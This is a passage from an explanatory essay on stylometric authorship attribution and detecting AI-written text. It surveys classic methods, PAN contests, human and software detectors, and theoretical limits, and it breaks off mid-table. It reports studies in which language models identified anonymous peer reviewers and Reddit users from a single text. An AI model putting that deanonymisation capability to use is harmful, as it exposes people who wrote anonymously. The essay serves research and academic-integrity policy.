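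They also applied it to a collection of legal opinions that Ben Ish Chai, a 19th-century rabbi in Baghdad, said he had found in an archive. Historians thought he had written them himself and perhaps disguised his style. The words that best separated the collection from his acknowledged work were its standard closing phrases. Once those were removed, the collection and his acknowledged work became hard to tell apart, while work by four other rabbis of the period remained distinct. This supports the historians' view, though there is no independent proof that he wrote the collection.

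### The impostors method

Unmasking needs many pieces of text and fails on short documents, including most student essays and emails. The impostors method tests whether two texts resemble each other more than they resemble texts by other people. Its simplest version learns to distinguish the suspected author from a few similar authors, the "impostors", and checks which of them the disputed text resembles most. When Koppel and colleagues tried this on the same 21 books, it recognised 19 of the 20 same-author pairs but only 125 of the 189 different-author pairs. If the true author isn't among the impostors, their writing could easily be closer to the suspect's than to any impostor's.

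A later version makes it much harder to pass by accident. Seidman (2013), in *Authorship Verification Using the Impostors Method*, used it as follows for English texts:

1. Collect about 1,100 documents from the web by searching for words that appear in a few sample texts.
2. Pick 100 of these impostors at random, and a random 40% of the words that the program measures.
3. Check whether the disputed text and the known text are more similar to each other than to any of the 100 impostors.
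4. Repeat the second and third steps 25 times and record how often the two texts pass.

If the two texts pass more than 70% of the time, the program attributes them to the same author. When the suspect has written several known texts, it compares the disputed text with each one and combines the results. Varying the words matters because another writer may share a few of the suspect's habits but is unlikely to resemble the suspect across many random sets of words. Computational Stylistics' *Authorship verification with the package 'stylo'* mentions that scholars have used a closely related method on the disputed writings of Julius Caesar.

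Unmasking and the impostors method make different mistakes, so combining them helps. When Koppel and colleagues accepted a "same author" verdict only if both methods agreed, they correctly classified all 189 different-author pairs and 18 of the 20 same-author pairs. They gave the impostors method no information about which verdicts to check, so this is a fair example of a second test that draws on different evidence.

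### Results from the PAN contests

Seidman's program came first overall in the 2013 verification contest at PAN, the workshop series that also tested plagiarism detectors. It was right on 75.3% of the test problems. Its accuracy was 80% in English and 83% in Greek, but only 60% in Spanish. It had scored 100% on the five Spanish training problems, which Seidman suspected were too few to set the program's thresholds properly.

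Later contests had far more training data, and the results depended heavily on what kinds of text the organisers paired. In 2021 they paired fan fiction stories set in different fictional worlds, so that programs couldn't rely on shared characters. The best program had an AUROC of about 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. In 2022 they paired different kinds of writing, such as an essay with a text message or an email with a business memo, and the best programs scored only about 0.6.

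A change of topic therefore seems to hinder recognition less than a change in the kind of writing. The unmasking study similarly found that, in legal opinions by three 20th-century rabbis, two rabbis' opinions on the same topic were easier to tell apart than one rabbi's opinions on different topics. But these were all legal opinions, so the comparison did not test a change in the kind of writing. People drop words in text messages and write full sentences in essays, which changes even the rates of function words. A university that compared a student's essay with the student's emails could easily mistake such differences for evidence of a second author.

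PAN ended the series after 2023. Bevendorff and colleagues describe its contest on recognising AI-written text, which began in 2024, as the successor.

### How a newspaper identified Robert Galbraith

In April 2013 a detective novel called *The Cuckoo's Calling* appeared under the name Robert Galbraith, supposedly a former military policeman. That July, an anonymous Twitter user told a journalist at The Sunday Times that J. K. Rowling had written it. The newspaper found that Galbraith and Rowling had the same agent and publisher, and asked two academics to compare the novel's prose with Rowling's.

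In 2013 the *Sunday Times* asked two experts whether J.K. Rowling had written *The Cuckoo's Calling*, a crime novel published under the name Robert Galbraith. One of them, the computer scientist Patrick Juola, compared the novel with Rowling's *The Casual Vacancy* and with books by three British crime writers. He measured word lengths, the hundred most common words, pairs of adjacent words and sequences of four characters. Rowling was the closest or second closest author on every measure. When the newspaper contacted her, she admitted that she was Galbraith.

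The stylistic evidence was fairly weak by itself. An author with no connection to the novel would have an even chance of finishing in the top two of the four authors on one measure, and one chance in 16 of doing so on all four measures if they were independent. They weren't, so the real chance was higher. Rowling was a serious suspect only because of the message, which originated with a partner at her law firm who had told his wife's best friend. Juola's analysis made the message credible enough to put to Rowling, and her admission confirmed that she had written the novel.

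How strong such evidence needs to be depends on its use. Clarke and Grant (2024), in *Impostors tending towards the wild*, discuss a version of the impostors method in a terrorism case and distinguish between using authorship analysis to narrow down the suspects, to help police obtain a search warrant, and to prove a case in court. The Galbraith analysis would have been good enough to narrow a search, but a court would have wanted more than four candidates.

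### From thousands of candidates to none

Researchers have shown that attribution can work even with a long list of candidates. In a 2013 paper, Koppel, Schler and Argamon described taking 2,000 words by each of 10,000 bloggers and trying to match 500-word extracts from other posts to the right blogger. Simply choosing the blogger whose writing was most similar gave the right answer 46% of the time.

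The researchers then let the program answer "don't know". It repeated the comparison 100 times, with a different random set of features each time, and named a blogger only if the same one came first in at least 90% of the comparisons. With 1,000 candidates, it named the right blogger for 39% of the extracts, and 93% of the names it gave were correct. *On the Feasibility of Internet-Scale Author Identification* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2012) raised the number of candidates to 100,000 blog authors. Its program's first guess was right about 20% of the time. When the program declined to answer if unsure, more than 80% of the answers it gave could be right, and it still identified about half as many authors.

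All of these programs had samples of every candidate's writing. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no list of candidates, no other samples and no access to the web.

Their largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for ICML 2020, a major machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor their authors' names had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the study's authors had helped run the conference and did this part of the work alone to keep the reviews confidential. The table shows how often each model named the right reviewer.

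| Model | Reviews with the right name |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5% |

A random guess from the names of all the reviewers would be right about once in 3,300 times. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of reviewers, its accuracy at naming who wrote each review in a sample of 2,000 rose from 55% to 76%. Some reviewers had kept their names off the list, so the highest possible score was 84%. Fable 5.2 was therefore right about nine times in ten on reviews by people on the list.

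The model's confidence also helped show which answers were right. On writing that had appeared in public only recently, such as Reddit comments, short stories and signed reviews, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time overall. It gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Someone who ignored the rest would avoid most of the errors and lose only about a fifth of the correct answers. When this model gives a confidence of 25%, its answer is evidently much more likely to be right than that figure suggests.

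### Style or subject matter?

The models used content as well as style. Their explanations mentioned the author's arguments and interests, along with punctuation and sentence structure. Among the public reviews, Fable 5.2 identified 80% of reviewers who had cited their own work and 17% of those who had not.

Desai and colleagues tested the role of subject matter in identifying authors, using 34 recent papers about language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords describing each paper and asked it to suggest two researchers who work on the problem. One of the two was an author in 12% of cases, and this rose to 53% when the model saw the title and abstract. When it read the full text, it correctly named an author for 76% of the papers. It had only one guess this time, so the rise from 53% to 76% understates how much the full text helped. But the full text also contains more subject matter,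 such as which earlier papers the authors discuss, so style may not explain the whole gain.

In another experiment, Desai and colleagues had a model reword texts to remove some of their style but keep their meaning, then repeated the test with Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. On reviews that six researchers had contributed from their private files, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. On papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%. Style therefore seems to matter a good deal in reviews, where several experts might make the same criticism, and much less in papers, where the research itself suggests who wrote them. Rewording may also have removed some telling details of content, so the fall in accuracy could overstate the role of style.

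### Authors the model doesn't know

Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 only a person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. It correctly identified who wrote 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of the reviews by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the author of 69% of comments by users who had posted more than 500 times in the same forum over the past year, but 2% of comments by users with no earlier activity there.

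Longer reasoning helped Fable 5.2 mainly with authors who were slightly familiar to it. For Reddit accounts that were a little familiar, the highest reasoning setting raised its accuracy from 8% to 38%. For unfamiliar accounts, accuracy was 0% at every setting except the highest, where it reached 8%. A much more capable model would presumably extract more from the same text, but it can't match a style to a name without having encountered that person's writing. It might still detect that two anonymous texts have the same author, because this verification problem doesn't require a name.

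This limits how far the result applies to ghostwriting. A model might recognise a professional ghostwriter who also publishes under their own name, but probably not a graduate student who writes essays for money and has published nothing. It also could not determine from memory whether an ordinary first-year student wrote an essay, though a teacher could give it the student's earlier work to compare.

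All these methods also assume that authors write more or less as they usually do. Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt (2012) found that earlier methods were much less accurate when writers deliberately changed their style.

Authors could be identified by style because the checkers had earlier samples of their work, and because the authors had habits they weren't monitoring. Mosteller and Wallace had 50 papers by Madison, Juola had a novel by Rowling, and Fable 5.2 had read a great deal by the reviewers it recognised. With those samples, the checker didn't need to be as good a writer as the author. Madison had no reason to think anyone would count how often he wrote "upon", and counting it takes no skill in constitutional argument.

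## Can people and programs tell AI writing from human writing?

Most people can't reliably tell AI writing from human writing. Some people who often edit AI text can, and so can the best current models. Results are harder to interpret when a model has reworded a person's text, because the right answer depends on how much AI help the rules allow.

Several studies from 2020 and 2021 found that untrained readers could not reliably recognise text from the language models of the time. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) review these studies in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* and point out that a few readers did very well. Models write much better now, which should make their text harder to recognise, but people have also had years of practice at reading it.

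### Exam answers by GPT-4

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023. Researchers submitted 63 exam scripts by GPT-4 for 33 invented students in five undergraduate psychology modules, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students. They gave GPT-4 each question with a one-sentence instruction and submitted its answers almost unchanged. The markers didn't know about the experiment.

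They reported concerns about four of the 63 scripts, or 6%, and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The AI scripts they didn't flag scored a little over five percentage points higher than the students' work, about half a degree classification. The one exception was a final-year module in which the AI scripts did worse than most students, but that module had only three AI scripts.

These markers had more reason to be suspicious than the lecturers who unknowingly graded bought essays. ChatGPT was in the news every day, and their department had told them to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true or cited irrelevant sources. Some had run exam questions through ChatGPT to compare the results. But the marking was anonymous, so they couldn't compare a script with the student's earlier work. Most of the AI scripts also gave them little text to judge, with four short answers limited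 to 200 words each. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the markers flagged none of the 17 full essays.

The experiment doesn't give a false positive rate. Students took the exams at home, and some probably used AI, so nobody could say whether a concern about a real student's script was mistaken. The experiment also doesn't show how well the markers would have done if someone had asked them to look for AI.

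### Readers who knew they were looking for AI

Russell and colleagues tested whether readers could tell AI articles from human ones. They collected 150 articles, mostly under 1,000 words, from eight American publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, they gave a language model the title, subtitle, publication and approximate length, and had it write its own version. They divided the articles into five batches of 60, half human and half AI. Readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, so that they couldn't easily match a human article with its AI version. They judged whether a human or an AI had written each article, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph. Nobody trained them or told them which answers were right.

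GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. Four of the readers had never used language models or didn't use them for writing. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles, but also flagged 51.7% of the human ones. If 5% of articles were AI-written, an article flagged by one of these readers would have only about a 5.5% chance of being AI-written. They were still confident, with an average rating of 4.03. One of the four used language models every day for other purposes, so familiarity with chatbots evidently isn't enough to recognize their writing.

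Five people who often used language models for writing or editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. Their average confidence was 4.39, only slightly higher than that of the readers whose accuracy was close to chance. Across all five batches, the majority vote of these five experts was right on 299 of 300 articles, missing one AI article and flagging no human ones. But 150 human articles are too few to establish a very low false positive rate. If the true rate were 2%, there would be about a 5% chance of no false alarms.

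Russell and colleagues chose their experts partly for their accuracy, so frequent users in general may not be as good as the study's title suggests. One expert had an almost perfect score in a pilot. The researchers then recruited ten more people with similar experience and tested them on five difficult articles. Five passed and judged the first batch of 60 articles. Four of those five classified at least 54 correctly and qualified, so six of the ten experienced recruits did not. The 92.7% is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the batch that the researchers used to select the experts. The other four batches are a fairer test, and in those the majority vote misclassified only one of 240 articles.

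### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and quotations in 22%. They knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed when sentences kept listing exactly three things. They became suspicious when every person quoted in an article spoke the same way. They pointed out that human reporters repeat the word "says", while models switch to "notes" or "explains". Only one expert noticed the names, though about two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned someone called Emily or Sarah.

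Inexperienced readers often looked at similar features but drew the wrong conclusions. They took any fancy word as a sign of AI. They also thought grammatical sentences were more likely to come from a person, when people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

The experts didn't seem to rely much on factual accuracy, so they could recognise an AI article about a subject they knew nothing about. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how well they would notice a false claim.

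A reader who relies on a model's habits can misjudge its writing when those habits change. One expert, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches. For the fourth batch, the researchers used OpenAI's newly released o1-pro, and the copyeditor caught five of its 30 articles. For the fifth, they told o1-pro to avoid the clues the experts relied on, and the copyeditor caught none. The new model used more contractions and slang, which the copyeditor took as signs of a human author. Without feedback, the copyeditor could not learn that this was a mistake. Another expert, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged nine of the 30 human articles as AI-written in the batch that included Claude's articles.

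The majority vote remained correct despite these failures because the experts looked for different things and the others could outvote whoever was wrong. A school that relied on one reader would not have this protection. Five readings cost about $14 per article, and each reader read only eight to 12 articles an hour.

### How automatic detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. As Scarfe and colleagues illustrate, after "the cat sat on the", the word "mat" is far more likely than "neutrino". Models tend to choose words that they consider probable, while people choose surprising ones more often. A detector can therefore run a finished text through a language model and record the probability the model gave to each word. The usual summary is called *perplexity*. If the n words of a text had the probabilities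 p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + … + log pₙ) / n)

Three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. Low perplexity suggests that a model wrote the text.

But a person who writes plainly about a familiar subject also produces predictable text. Newer methods try to allow for this. A program called Binoculars compares how surprising the text is to one language model with how surprising a second model's predictions are to the first. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with many altered versions of it. If the original is clearly more likely than those versions, a model probably wrote it.

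Other detectors are classifiers, which learn to tell AI writing from human writing by training on examples of both. To train Pangram, a commercial classifier, its developers took human texts from 2021 or earlier, when few people used language models, and had a model write a counterpart to each with the same topic and length (*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, 2024). For a review of a business, the prompt might ask for another review of the same business with the same star rating and a similar number of words (*DAMAGE*, 2025). For a student's essay, a model first suggests a title and then writes a new essay to fit it. If the human texts were about restaurants and the AI texts were about climate change, the classifier might learn to tell the topics apart rather than the writing. The developers also look for human texts that the classifier wrongly flags and train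 it further on those.

Russell and colleagues ran several detectors on their 300 articles. The table shows the percentage of AI articles that each caught. GPTZero is another commercial classifier.

| AI articles written by | Majority of five experts | Weakest expert | Pangram | GPTZero | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 80 | 100 | 97 | 93 |
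| GPT-4o, then reworded | 100 | 87 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| o1-pro | 97 | 17 | 100 | 77 | 73 |
| o1-pro, avoiding the experts' clues | 100 | 0 | 90 | 47 | 7 |

All three programs did well on plain text from GPT-4o. Binoculars did much worse once a model had reworded the articles sentence by sentence, and nearly failed on the last batch. Pangram held up much better and wrongly flagged three of the 150 human articles. A test on GPT-4o alone would have made the three programs look equally good. (The next section discusses attempts to evade detectors.)

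### Asking a language model

Russell and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether a model had written each article. Even with a guidebook based on the experts' clues, it caught only 78% of the AI articles at best, and almost none of the last batch. It wrongly flagged about 11% of the human ones.

Newer models do much better without a guidebook. In the study that tested whether models could name human authors, Desai and colleagues also gave 72 models a simpler task. Each model read one document at a time and judged separately who had the ideas and who wrote the prose. They use "ideas" to mean what the author decided to say, including the claims, the events and the way the text is organised. For example, a story can have AI ideas and human prose if a model made up the plot and a person wrote it in their own words.

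Ten of the models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, which included student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. To measure false positives, Desai and colleagues used 9,687 English documents whose human authorship they trusted. Pangram's newer version, 4.1, had no false positives, and Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly judged one document to be AI-written. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each had a false positive rate of 0.1%. The cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a rate of about 2%.

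Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1 also caught about 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Even if only 5% of documents were AI-written, a detector that caught 97% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the human-written ones would be right in about 98% of its flags. The corresponding figure for the markers trained to spot bought essays was 25%.

These error rates are low partly because the researchers left out 2,002 supposedly human documents, including all the non-English ones, over concerns such as machine translation. Putting them back raises the rates, but the three best models still classify at least 99% of the human documents' prose correctly. The rates may also be higher on new writing. Among 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% as AI-written. It is unknown whether those flags were errors, because the only evidence that people wrote the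 articles was Pangram's classification.

### Improvement over time

Desai and colleagues compared all 72 models on a sample of 860 documents. The table gives the accuracy of three of the models. In the last column, an answer counts as correct only if the model was right about both the prose and the ideas.

| Model | Released | Prose | Ideas | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% |
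| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% |

These averages give equal weight to the four combinations of human or AI ideas with human or AI prose. A program that always gave the same answer would therefore score 25% in the last column, and GPT-4o did barely better. Two years later, the best model answered both questions correctly about nine times in ten.

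The averages also give a quarter of their weight to just 50 short stories, the only documents with AI ideas and human prose. Claude Fable 5.2 was right about the ideas in 98% of these stories, while Gemini 4 Argon, which did nearly as well as Fable on prose, was right in only 30%.

Accuracy was closely correlated with general ability (0.94) across the 61 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. This may be because more capable models are better at interpreting text, but newer models have also been trained on far more AI writing. Desai and colleagues report that a detector labelled 31% of the text in a filtered collection of web pages from August 2026 as AI-generated. If exposure explains much of the improvement, a very capable model with little AI text in its training data might be less accurate.

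The datasets were public, so the documents and their labels might also have been in the models' training data. Desai and colleagues therefore tested models on 200 stories newer than that data. Accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. They also checked whether models relied on dates, because Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes wrote that a text must be human because it predated language models. Changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 altered at most four of its verdicts on either question, no more than repeating the question did.

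Bradley Emi, one of the researchers, works for Pangram Labs, which provided credits for the study. These ties are a reason for some caution about Pangram's perfect score on human documents. But the main finding, that general-purpose models can match Pangram, doesn't obviously help the company. At list prices, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents and Pangram $376. Desai and colleagues also cite a test by another company, Vals AI, in which Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were competitive with commercial detectors.

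### Human text that a model polished

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) reach a much more negative conclusion in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They took 642 abstracts of published papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half came from 2013 to 2015, before tools like ChatGPT, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash "refine" each abstract, and separately had it write a new one from the paper. They ran GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram (3.2) on the original, refined and new abstracts. The table shows the percentage that each detector flagged.

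| | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0 | 0 | 15 | 9 |
| Refined by Gemini | 64 | 38 | 80 | 49 |
| New abstract by Gemini | 97 | 84 | 97 | 85 |

Karr and colleagues worry that a student who uses AI only to improve the wording could face the same accusation as one who has it write everything. They suggest that this would be especially unfair to people who use AI to write in a second language, though they didn't test that group.

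However, the refined abstracts do not represent light editing very well. The prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and required at least some changes. Someone who only asks a model to correct the grammar would keep more of their own wording and might be much less likely to trigger a flag.

Nobody asked the researchers who wrote the recent originals whether they had used AI, so it is also unclear how many of the flags on those abstracts were mistakes. Neither detector flagged any of the older originals, so the flags on recent ones may show that scientists now use AI to write abstracts. Human style could also have changed in ways that the detectors misclassify as AI. Pangram flagged 2% of recent originals in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians might use AI more than chemists do, or long words and academic vocabulary might make their abstracts look AI-written,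 since both features were associated with higher scores.

### Provenance as a matter of degree

Karr and colleagues describe the flags on refined abstracts as a kind of false positive. Desai and colleagues included the same abstracts in their data but labelled the refined ones as human ideas in AI prose, so in their study flagging the prose of such an abstract counts as correct. The two groups disagree about which texts a detector should flag, and measuring its scores more carefully wouldn't settle that.

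The choice of rule makes a large difference to the error rates. The table shows two possible rules applied to Pangram's results on the 2013–15 originals, the refined abstracts and the new abstracts (306 of each).

| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI may not write or reword anything | 81% | 0% |
| AI may refine an abstract but not write a new one | 97% | 32% |

Under the first rule, Pangram misses some rewording but wrongly flags no one. Under the second, it catches nearly every new abstract but also flags about a third of the permitted ones. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, since raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 on the recent abstracts only reduced the share of refined abstracts flagged from 85% to 80%.

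Calculating sensitivity and the false positive rate requires classing each text as either legitimate or illicit. That is usually reasonable for a copied passage or a bought essay, but it works less well for a text that a person and a model wrote together, because the model may have changed one word or nearly all of them. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, though in one of their datasets the lightest edits changed a median of only 2% of the words. This may partly explain why Claude Fable 5.2 correctly classified the prose of only 81% of texts with human ideas and AI prose, compared with 96.5% of fully AI-written ones. The researchers didn't score Pangram 4.1 on the mixed texts because it labels a text AI-assisted only after the editing passes a certain threshold.

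The PAN contests have also included a task on the degree of collaboration between people and AI. Bevendorff and colleagues note that the limit of acceptable AI text in academic work is becoming less clear.

A detector's percentage doesn't solve this problem either. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's percentages are the program's outputs, not independently established shares of AI-written text. It adds that the developers' documentation for version 4.1 excludes AI translations and reference lists from the intended uses. If a student writes an essay in Polish and has a model translate it, every idea may be the student's even though the model chose every English word.

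A university that cares about the thinking could ask a model to judge only where the ideas came from. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly identified the ideas as human in 99% of the sampled texts that had human ideas and AI prose. Karr and colleagues argue that detector scores can't show who contributed what, and recommend also looking at drafts, revision histories and the author's own explanation. The results on ideas weaken that argument for texts in which all the ideas came from a human or all came from an AI. But the test labeled every document's ideas as either human or AI, and neither label fits the work of a student who asks a model for ten arguments, rejects eight and develops the other two.

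## Does detection get harder as the writer improves?

In theory, AI text gets harder to detect as it becomes more like human text, and impossible to detect if the two are identical. But a more capable model doesn't necessarily write more like a person. The training that makes a model useful also gives it recognisable habits, and so far the best detectors have more than kept up with the models. Detectors do much worse when someone has changed a text to avoid detection.

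### Total variation distance

The *total variation distance*, or TV, between AI and human text is the most by which any detector's sensitivity could exceed its false positive rate. It is 0 if people and the model produce every text with the same probability, and 1 if no text could come from both.

Suppose there were only three possible texts. People write them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and a model writes them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. The best a detector can do is flag the third text, which catches 50% of the model's output and 20% of people's, so TV is 0.3. If half of all texts come from the model, the lowest possible error rate is

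(1 − TV) / 2

or 35% in this example. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, explains that no better program can reduce this figure, because the error comes from the overlap between the two kinds of writing.

*On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) says researchers disagree about whether detection is possible, and mentions an attempt to show that perfect detection is mathematically impossible. Perfect detection is impossible whenever a person and a model could both have written the same text. But this doesn't rule out a detector that makes one mistake in a million texts, so the result has little practical importance.

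### An upper limit for any detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used TV to limit how high any detector's AUROC can be. By the definition of TV,

sensitivity ≤ false positive rate + TV

and sensitivity can't exceed 1. The highest ROC curve these limits allow starts at a sensitivity of TV, rises in a straight line until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area above it is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

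AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)² / 2 = 1/2 + TV − TV² / 2

A TV of 0.2 allows an AUROC of at most 0.68, and a TV of 0.5 allows at most 0.875. For many pairs of distributions, even an ideal detector would do worse. For a university to catch 90% of AI essays while wrongly flagging only 1% of human-written essays, the TV must be at least 0.89.

### More text from the same source

Evidence that is weak in one text can add up over many. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of a social media account that belongs to either a person or a bot. Suppose a feature of style appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, and the posts don't otherwise differ. TV is then 0.1, and the AUROC for a single post is only 0.55.

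With 100 posts, a detector can count how many have the feature. The expected count is about 55 for a bot and 45 for a person, with a standard deviation of about five, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. With 400 posts, the expected counts are 220 and 180, the standard deviation is about ten, and the AUROC is above 0.99. The difference between the expected counts grows in proportion to the number of posts, while the standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of posts needed for the same AUROC.

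Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem gives the number of independent texts, n, needed to reach a given AUROC:

n = Ω( (1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC)) )

This bound is better understood as a number of samples that is always enough, up to a constant factor, although Ω normally means "at least in proportion to", which would make it a minimum. It can't be a minimum because some differences show up much sooner. Suppose a bot writes exactly like a person except that a tenth of its posts contain a phrase no person would use. TV is again 0.1, but 44 posts give a 99% chance of finding the phrase, with no false positives.

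The theorem also assumes that the texts are independent and all come from the same source. Sadasivan and colleagues object that sentences in a document are often correlated, and that a teacher can't ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. A second theorem by Chakraborty and colleagues allows for dependence, but requires more samples as the dependence gets stronger. A student may also write some essays alone and others with a model, so that the essays have no single source.

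In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, giving a simple detector two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the scores follow normal distributions, a second independent passage should have raised it to only about 0.81, so something else probably helped.

Collecting more text can even make a false accusation look more convincing. No individual writes like the average person, and if a student's natural style resembles AI writing, ten of her essays will show the resemblance more consistently than one. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors judged 91 English language-test essays by non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays, and all seven flagged the same 18. Those detectors are now out of date, and a later study of a different exam found near-perfect detection with no bias against non-native speakers.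 But collecting more essays from the students who wrote those 18 would probably not have cleared them. Comparing a new essay with a student's own supervised work would be fairer.

Schnell also points out that an oral examiner isn't limited by the total variation distance between human and model essays, because the examiner can choose questions that a person and a model would answer differently.

### Estimating the share of AI text in a whole literature

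With enough documents, researchers can estimate how many are AI-written without judging any one of them. Suppose a word appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI abstracts. If it appears in 3% of the 100,000 abstracts published in a year, the share written by AI is

(3% − 1%) / (11% − 1%) = 20%

Random variation would change this estimate by only about one percentage point either way, but the word is a poor detector. People wrote 800 of the 3,000 abstracts that contain it, and 17,800 of the 20,000 AI abstracts don't contain it.

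*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) applied a more elaborate version of this method to peer reviews for AI conferences and estimated that models had written or substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak et al., 2025) compared word frequencies in biomedical abstracts with what earlier years would predict, and concluded that models had processed at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024. This figure is a minimum because an AI-written abstract may contain none of the words whose use had risen sharply.

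Both methods depend on knowing how people would have written without AI. If scientists pick up a word from reading AI text, the estimates will count some of their own writing as AI-written.

### Is a more capable model closer to human writing?

The bound on AUROC depends on TV, not on the model's capability. To conclude that detection will get harder, Sadasivan and colleagues also assume that more advanced models imitating human text will have a smaller TV. They acknowledge that this is very hard to test, because nobody can measure the probability of every possible text. Their evidence comes from small neural networks trained on artificial three-symbol sequences and from four sizes of GPT-2, whose vocabulary they reduced to five symbols. In both cases, larger models had a smaller TV.

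Those models were trained only to predict text, which meant imitating it. Today's assistants are also post-trained to give helpful and polished answers. If raters prefer numbered lists, a model will learn to write more of them than people do. A model can therefore become less human-like while becoming more useful.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after post-training. They gave both versions the same human-written openings of news articles, essays, abstracts, stories and opinion pieces, and kept continuations of similar length. Pangram flagged 9.2% of the original models' continuations and 98.5% of the post-trained models'. GPTZero flagged 2.9% and 84.5%.

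Commercial detectors are probably trained mostly on assistants' output, so they may miss the original models' text because it is unfamiliar rather than human-like. But Anand and colleagues also measured how much each continuation overlapped word for word with a large collection of text from before 2023. The human continuations overlapped most and the post-trained models' least, which supports their conclusion without relying on a detector.

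Other studies point the same way:

- *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that the model with the best overall performance was a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training.
- *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measured TV directly, though from stated probabilities and not from human writing. Instruction training increased it by 0.15 to 0.34 on average in three families of models.
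- *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text on 24 features of style. On average, 19.9 features differed by more than 10%, and the most advanced models were no closer to human text than the others. Models that had only learned to predict text also differed from people on most features, so post-training can't be the only cause.

The success of recent detectors also sets a minimum for TV. Gemini 4 Carbon had a sensitivity of about 97% with almost no false positives, which is possible only if TV was at least about 0.97 for the documents that Desai and colleagues used. Some of that distance may come from other differences between the two collections, such as their subjects. Still, such a large distance is hard to reconcile with the idea that recent models' ordinary writing is nearly indistinguishable from people's.

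Models from different developers are recognisable too. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces, then asked other models which developer's model had written each one. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Those models included two released after Claude Opus 5.5.

A capable model might still be able to write like a person if its developer trained it to. It would probably do so better than a weak model, and Sadasivan and colleagues' argument would then apply.

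### Writers and detectors both improve

Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, separated the effect of better writers from the effect of better detectors. Each of 15 models, drawn from three generations, wrote 1,000 short texts. Every model then judged all 15,000 of these texts and 1,000 human texts. The table shows the average error rates.

| Models used as detectors | Missed text by 2023–early 2024 models | Missed text by 2024–25 models | Missed text by 2026 models | Human text wrongly flagged |
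|---|---|---|---|---|
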